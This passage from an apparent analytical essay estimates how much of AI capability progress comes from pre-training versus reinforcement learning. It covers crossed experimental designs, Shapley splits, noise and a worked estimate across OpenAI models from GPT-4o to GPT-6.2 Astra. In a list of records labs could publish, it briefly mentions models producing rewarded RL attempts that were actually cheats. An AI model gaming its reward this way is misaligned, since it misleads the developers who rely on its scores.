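On a logarithmic scale, text accounts for 66% of the sum of the two separate gains. Its factor is 3.2 times as large as the other, but that ratio does not measure its share of the progress.

The researchers also fitted an equation that models each score as an average plus an effect of the recipe and an effect of the text. It explained 88% of the variation across the grid, so they concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. However, their efficiency figures suggest a large overlap. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold.

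Both findings can be true because the equation describes all 49 combinations, while the combined gain depends on only two of them, the oldest recipe with the oldest text and the newest recipe with the newest text. If the separate gains are also measured from the 2019 combination, text accounts for 92% of the combined gain when it is counted first and 52% when it is counted second. Under the Shapley split, text's share is 72%.

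Noise makes it hard to tell how large the overlap is. The researchers trained at least three models with different random seeds for each point on the efficiency curves, but only one for each cell of the grid. The 12% of variation that the equation doesn't explain therefore includes both real interaction and chance. The NeoX recipe beat GPT-2's at smaller budgets but did worse at $10^{19}$ operations, a reversal that may also be due to chance. Results at this scale are also sensitive to the learning rate, and the researchers expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars.

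The measured gain also depends on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a corpus that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did worse on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The questions in OLMES are mostly about ordinary English prose, so much of the Pile may have been irrelevant to them. Newer corpora also use filters that predict which text will improve a model's performance. If those filters favour text that helps with multiple-choice tests, part of the 12-fold gain comes from training towards the benchmark.

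The most important caveat is that the largest budget was $10^{19}$ operations, a ten-millionth of the $10^{26}$ that McCandlish gave as the threshold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The researchers point out that many changes to model recipes exist to keep very large runs stable or make them affordable, and small runs need neither. Careful data filtering probably helps small networks most, because they can learn less. Relative to data, model recipes could therefore matter much more at the frontier.

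### Crossing bases with environments

The same design would work for RL. A developer would train last year's base model and this year's separately on last year's environments and on this year's, using the same algorithm, graders and RL compute in all four runs. The four resulting models would then take two kinds of test, one resembling the new environments and one unlike either set. These invented scores show why the second kind is necessary.

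| Model | Tasks like the new environments | Tasks unlike either set |
|---|---|---|
| Old base, old environments | 30 | 30 |
| Old base, new environments | 50 | 33 |
| New base, old environments | 40 | 40 |
| New base, new environments | 66 | 46 |

On the familiar tasks the total gain is 36 points, and in the Shapley split the new environments account for 23 of them, or 64%. On the unfamiliar tasks the gain is 16 points, and the environments account for 4.5, or 28%. The environments therefore mattered more than the base on familiar tasks but far less on unfamiliar ones, which an analyst who saw results only for the familiar tasks would miss.

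People who don't sell training environments should write the unfamiliar tasks, using different tools and scoring methods, and keep them private until all four models are finished. The tasks can't be entirely unrelated to training, since almost any useful task requires reading, planning or calculation. It would help to include several test sets that are increasingly different from the training environments, and to report how quickly the gain shrinks.

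This year's tasks suit this year's base model. The old base may fail every attempt at many of them and learn nothing, so the new environments would look useless with it. The developer should report how many tasks each base solves at least once in 64 attempts, then repeat the experiment with only the tasks that both bases sometimes solve. The repeat shows whether the new tasks are more useful for training when both models can learn from them, but it leaves out the hardest tasks, which may be the main reason for buying new environments.

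If this year's mid-training included RL attempts from last year's environments, the new base has already been trained on those environments. To measure the effect, the developer would need a third base, made by repeating mid-training without those attempts, and would have to put it through the same RL. The difference between the two new bases' scores after RL is the contribution of the reused attempts. Scoring all three bases before RL would also show how much of that contribution was already visible.

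Each combination also needs several runs. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and there are $n$ runs per cell, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

In the second column of the table, the interaction is 46 − 40 − 33 + 30, or 3 points. With $\sigma$ equal to 2, one run per cell gives a standard error of 4 points, too large to detect an interaction of that size. Sixteen runs per cell reduce the error to 1 point. Few companies would pay for the 64 full-scale RL runs this requires, so most would have to use smaller base models and accept the risk that the result changes with scale.

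The same design can include graders, algorithms and compute. With two versions of each, as well as two bases and two sets of environments, there are 32 combinations. A well-chosen half of them is enough to estimate the effect of every factor and every interaction between two factors, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. There is some reason to doubt that assumption, because a task's value depends on both the base and the grader.

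### Records that would make the division possible

Outsiders could do much of this analysis if a laboratory published the following for each new model:

- the exact base model from which post-training began, and its scores before RL
- how much of its pre-training and mid-training text came from models, which models wrote it, and whether those had been through RL
- the teachers used in distillation, with the base model and training history of each
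- the number of environments and tasks by subject, how many are new since the last model, and how often the model solved them before and after RL
- the share of rewarded attempts that turned out, on inspection, to be cheats
- RL compute, with separate figures for the model's own attempts, weight updates, grading and monitoring
- which environments a developer or supplier built from a public benchmark or to resemble one
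- scores for old bases with new RL, and for new bases with old RL

Publishing some of this information would reveal a company's plans to competitors. Barber and Denain give confidentiality as one reason developers build their own environments. A company could still publish ratios, such as the growth in tasks since its previous model, or let an outside evaluator inspect the records and report the resulting shares.

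The companies may not know those shares themselves. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Denain thought it plausible that individual teams track their own measures, such as efficiency gains in pre-training, and that staff predict partly by intuition how the teams' improvements will combine.

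## A worked estimate: OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-4o scores 127 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released two and a half years later, in November 2026, scores 176.4. This estimate divides the 49.4-point gain between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Over the same period, the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by 0.143, from 0.904 to 0.761.

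OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for an earlier model in the same series, it credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Several things changed at once between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, so an estimate has to use the models in between, where one stage changed far more than the other. The table arranges 机器之心's list of scores by base model and later training.

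| | Ordinary chat training | o3's later training | Astra's later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's base (loss 0.904) | 127 | 149 | unknown |
| GPT-4.5's base (loss 0.876) | 137 | unknown | unknown |
| Astra's base (loss 0.761) | unknown | unknown | 176.4 |

Two of the four known scores fit their cells only approximately, because o3's base had a slightly lower loss (0.902) than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5's chat training was nine months newer than GPT-4o's. "Later training" here covers mid-training, fine-tuning and RL, together with the longer thinking they make possible.

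### Crediting later training first

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. If all 22 points go to later training, its share of the whole gain is

$$\frac{149-127}{176.4-127}=\frac{22}{49.4}\approx 45\%$$

The other 27.4 points came between o3 and Astra, when both the base and the later training improved. The table doesn't show how much each contributed. Pre-training's share of the whole gain could therefore be anywhere from 0%, if later training produced all 27.4 points, to 55%, if the better base did.

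### Crediting pre-training first

GPT-4.5 offers a way to start from the other side. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, without reasoning training. That is about 357 points per unit of loss. Extending this rate over the whole fall in loss gives

$$\frac{10}{0.028}\times 0.143\approx 51 \text{ points}$$

This is 103% of the gain. Adding the 45% already credited to later training brings the total to about 148%, or 73 points credited for a gain of 49.4 points.

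The first calculation supports the claim that later training produced nearly half of the gain, but the second seems to show that pre-training produced all of it. An analyst who made only one of these calculations might not notice a problem.

### Which assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that equal falls in loss add equal numbers of points. The calculation applies the rate from one pair of models to a fall in loss five times as large, so each point of error in GPT-4.5's score changes the result by about five points. The result would be 41 points if GPT-4.5 had scored 135 instead of 137, and about 26 if half of its 10-point lead came from newer chat training.

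The rate also implies, absurdly, that OpenAI's reasoning training lowered Astra's score by almost two points. Adding 51.1 points to GPT-4o's 127 gives 178.1, so Astra's base with ordinary chat training would score higher than Astra itself.

The rate that would fit is much lower. If later training stopped improving after o3, the better base produced all of the remaining 27.4 points. Loss fell by 0.141 from o3 to Astra, so the rate would be 194 points per unit of loss, or 54% of the rate from GPT-4.5. Any improvement in later training since o3 would make this rate even lower.

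Adding the two credits is a separate mistake, because the sum is valid only if neither change affects the value of the other. The 22 points measure what later training did for an old base, while the 51 points estimate what a better base would do without reasoning training. For both credits to be right, later training would have to add 22 points to GPT-4o's base and subtract almost two from Astra's, an interaction of about −24 points. In the controlled chess experiments, RL added more to better bases, so an error in the extended rate is much more likely than such a large negative interaction.

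The calculation also doesn't control for thinking time. The 22 points include the benefit of o3's long chain of thought, whereas GPT-4.5 gained its 10 points without one. RL's effect at equal answer length should therefore be less than 22 points.

Longer working time per task is less likely to explain the most recent gains. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times come from simulations, and the difference between them may partly reflect faster software.

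### The rate from open-weight models

Ivanov's regression gives an estimate that does not depend on GPT-4.5. In it, open-weight reasoning models gained 6.9 ECI points a year at constant loss. Over two and a half years that is

$$6.9\times 2.5\approx 17 \text{ points}$$

or 35% of the 49.4-point gain.

One reason this check is rough is that the two indices have different scales. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores 128.8 and o3 scores 147.1, a gain of 18.3 points compared with 22 on the AECI. If other gains are also 1.2 times as large on the AECI, the 17 points become about 21, or 42% of the total.

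The models behind the yearly rate are a bigger problem. The rate leaves out the jump that came with the first reasoning models. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, which is more than the rate predicts for the whole two and a half years. Open-weight developers may also improve their later training faster or slower than OpenAI does.

The rate is more useful for the period after o3, when all of OpenAI's leading models were reasoning models. The 19 months from o3 to Astra give

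$$6.9\times\frac{19}{12}\approx 10.9 \text{ points}$$

Subtracting this from the remaining 27.4 points leaves 16.5 for the better base model. Later training then accounts for 32.9 of the 49.4 points, or 67%, and pre-training for 33%. Using the ends of Ivanov's 95% interval instead gives pre-training a share of 27% to 40%. That interval covers only the statistical error in the regression, not the possibility that OpenAI's models follow a different rate from open-weight models.

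### The range that survives

Some limits hold without the open-weight rate, although they need three assumptions of their own:

- On GPT-4o's base, Astra's later training would do at least as well as o3's did.
- With ordinary chat training, Astra's base would score at least as high as GPT-4.5.
- A better base does not reduce the number of points that later training adds.

The first assumption implies that later training adds at least 22 points on the old base, so changing the base afterwards adds at most 27.4. The second implies that changing the base before any reasoning training adds at least 10 points. The third implies that a better base adds at least as much after later training as before it. Pre-training therefore gets between 10 and 27.4 points, whichever change the analyst counts first. That is 20% to 55% of the total gain, which leaves 45% to 80% for later training. The Shapley split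 is in the same range because it averages the two orders.

The lower limit holds only if GPT-4.5's whole 10-point lead came from its base. If only 5 of those points came from the base, pre-training's share could be as low as 10%. The upper limit depends on the third assumption, for which the evidence is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, RL added less once the base had been trained on enough of the harder problems. If something similar happened with OpenAI's models, pre-training's share could be more than 55% when it is counted first.

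The public index gives nearly the same limits. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 37.2 points above GPT-4o. o3's gain of 18.3 points is 49% of that, which puts the upper limit on pre-training's share at 51%. GPT-4.5 scored about 8 points above GPT-4o on one version of the index, which puts the lower limit at about 22%. This estimate ends at GPT-6 Astra, a slightly earlier model than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the scores may come from different versions of the index, but the change of scale affects the result less than the assumptions do.

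Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, and this second pair makes the lower half of the range more likely. GPT-5.5 Pro scores about 14 points more than o3-pro on the public index, which puts it at roughly 160. The path from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra then has three steps.

| Step | What changed | Approximate gain on the public ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | Mostly the base | 8 |
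| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | Mostly later training | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra | Both | 6 |

Only 6 of the 37 points are left to divide. Pre-training's share of the total is 22% if none of those 6 came from the better base, and 38% if all of them did. Some of the 23 points come from the Pro model spending more computing on each answer than the ordinary one. The path also counts the first improvement in the base before any reasoning training. If a better base makes RL work better, that order gives pre-training less credit. Even so, this estimate and the one from open-weight models both put pre-training's share at around a third, and they use different evidence for the period after o3.

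### The measurement that would narrow it

OpenAI could replace much of this reasoning with one experiment, by giving GPT-6.2 Astra's base only the later training that o3 received. If the resulting model scored 165, the better base would add 16 points with o3's later training held fixed, and the improvement in later training since o3 would add the other 11.4.

Under the third assumption, the better base would then add between 10 and 16 points with ordinary chat training, and between 16 and 27.4 with Astra's later training. The Shapley split would give pre-training between 13 and 21.7 points, or 26% to 44%. This range is half as wide as before, as it would be for any score between 159 and 176.4.

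The reverse experiment, running Astra's later training on GPT-4o's base, could narrow the range further. If that model scored 160, the better base would be worth 16.4 points when counted last and between 10 and 16.4 when counted first, so pre-training's Shapley share would be between 27% and 33%. But many of Astra's RL tasks may be too hard for GPT-4o's base to learn from, which would make a low score difficult to interpret. Running o3's recipe on the new base is less likely to have this problem, although many of the tasks might be too easy for that base.

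Anthropic has already published something close to such a comparison. According to 机器之心, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training in the same group, with base losses of 0.243 and 0.237. Fable 5.2 scores 2 AECI points higher, or 333 points per unit of loss in Anthropic's units. At that rate, the 0.042 fall in loss from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 would account for 14 points, or 36%, of the 38.9-point gain. But an error of up to 2 points in either direction in the 2-point difference could put the result anywhere from zero to 28 points. A useful version of the experiment needs two base models whose losses differ by much more.

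### A checklist for published claims

These questions apply to any claim that RL or pre-training caused a given share of progress.

1. **Which models and dates does the evidence cover?** The summary of Faisal's article states that "reinforcement learning, not loss, now drives capability gains". The comparisons at nearly constant loss behind it end with o3 in April 2025, before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, so they don't support the word "now".
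2. **What is the alternative?** It could be no RL at all or last year's RL.
3. **Which score is the claim about?** GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but 164 on its software engineering index, as Lee reports. A share calculated for one subject need not hold for the other.
4. **What does "RL" include?** Many comparisons count mid-training, fine-tuning on another model's answers, longer thinking and access to tools as part of it.
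5. **Did earlier RL help to make the base?** Its pre-training or mid-training text may include output from RL-trained models.
6. **Does the claim give the share for both orders of change?** If separate shares add up to more than 100%, the analyst has probably counted an interaction twice or extended a rate too far.
7. **How far does the estimate go beyond its data?** The 51-point credit for pre-training came from a fivefold extension of one comparison.
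8. **Is timing the only evidence?** nostalgebraist points out that people now attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, an explanation nobody offered for OpenAI's similar one in 2024. A claim about causes should include a prediction that its rivals do not share.
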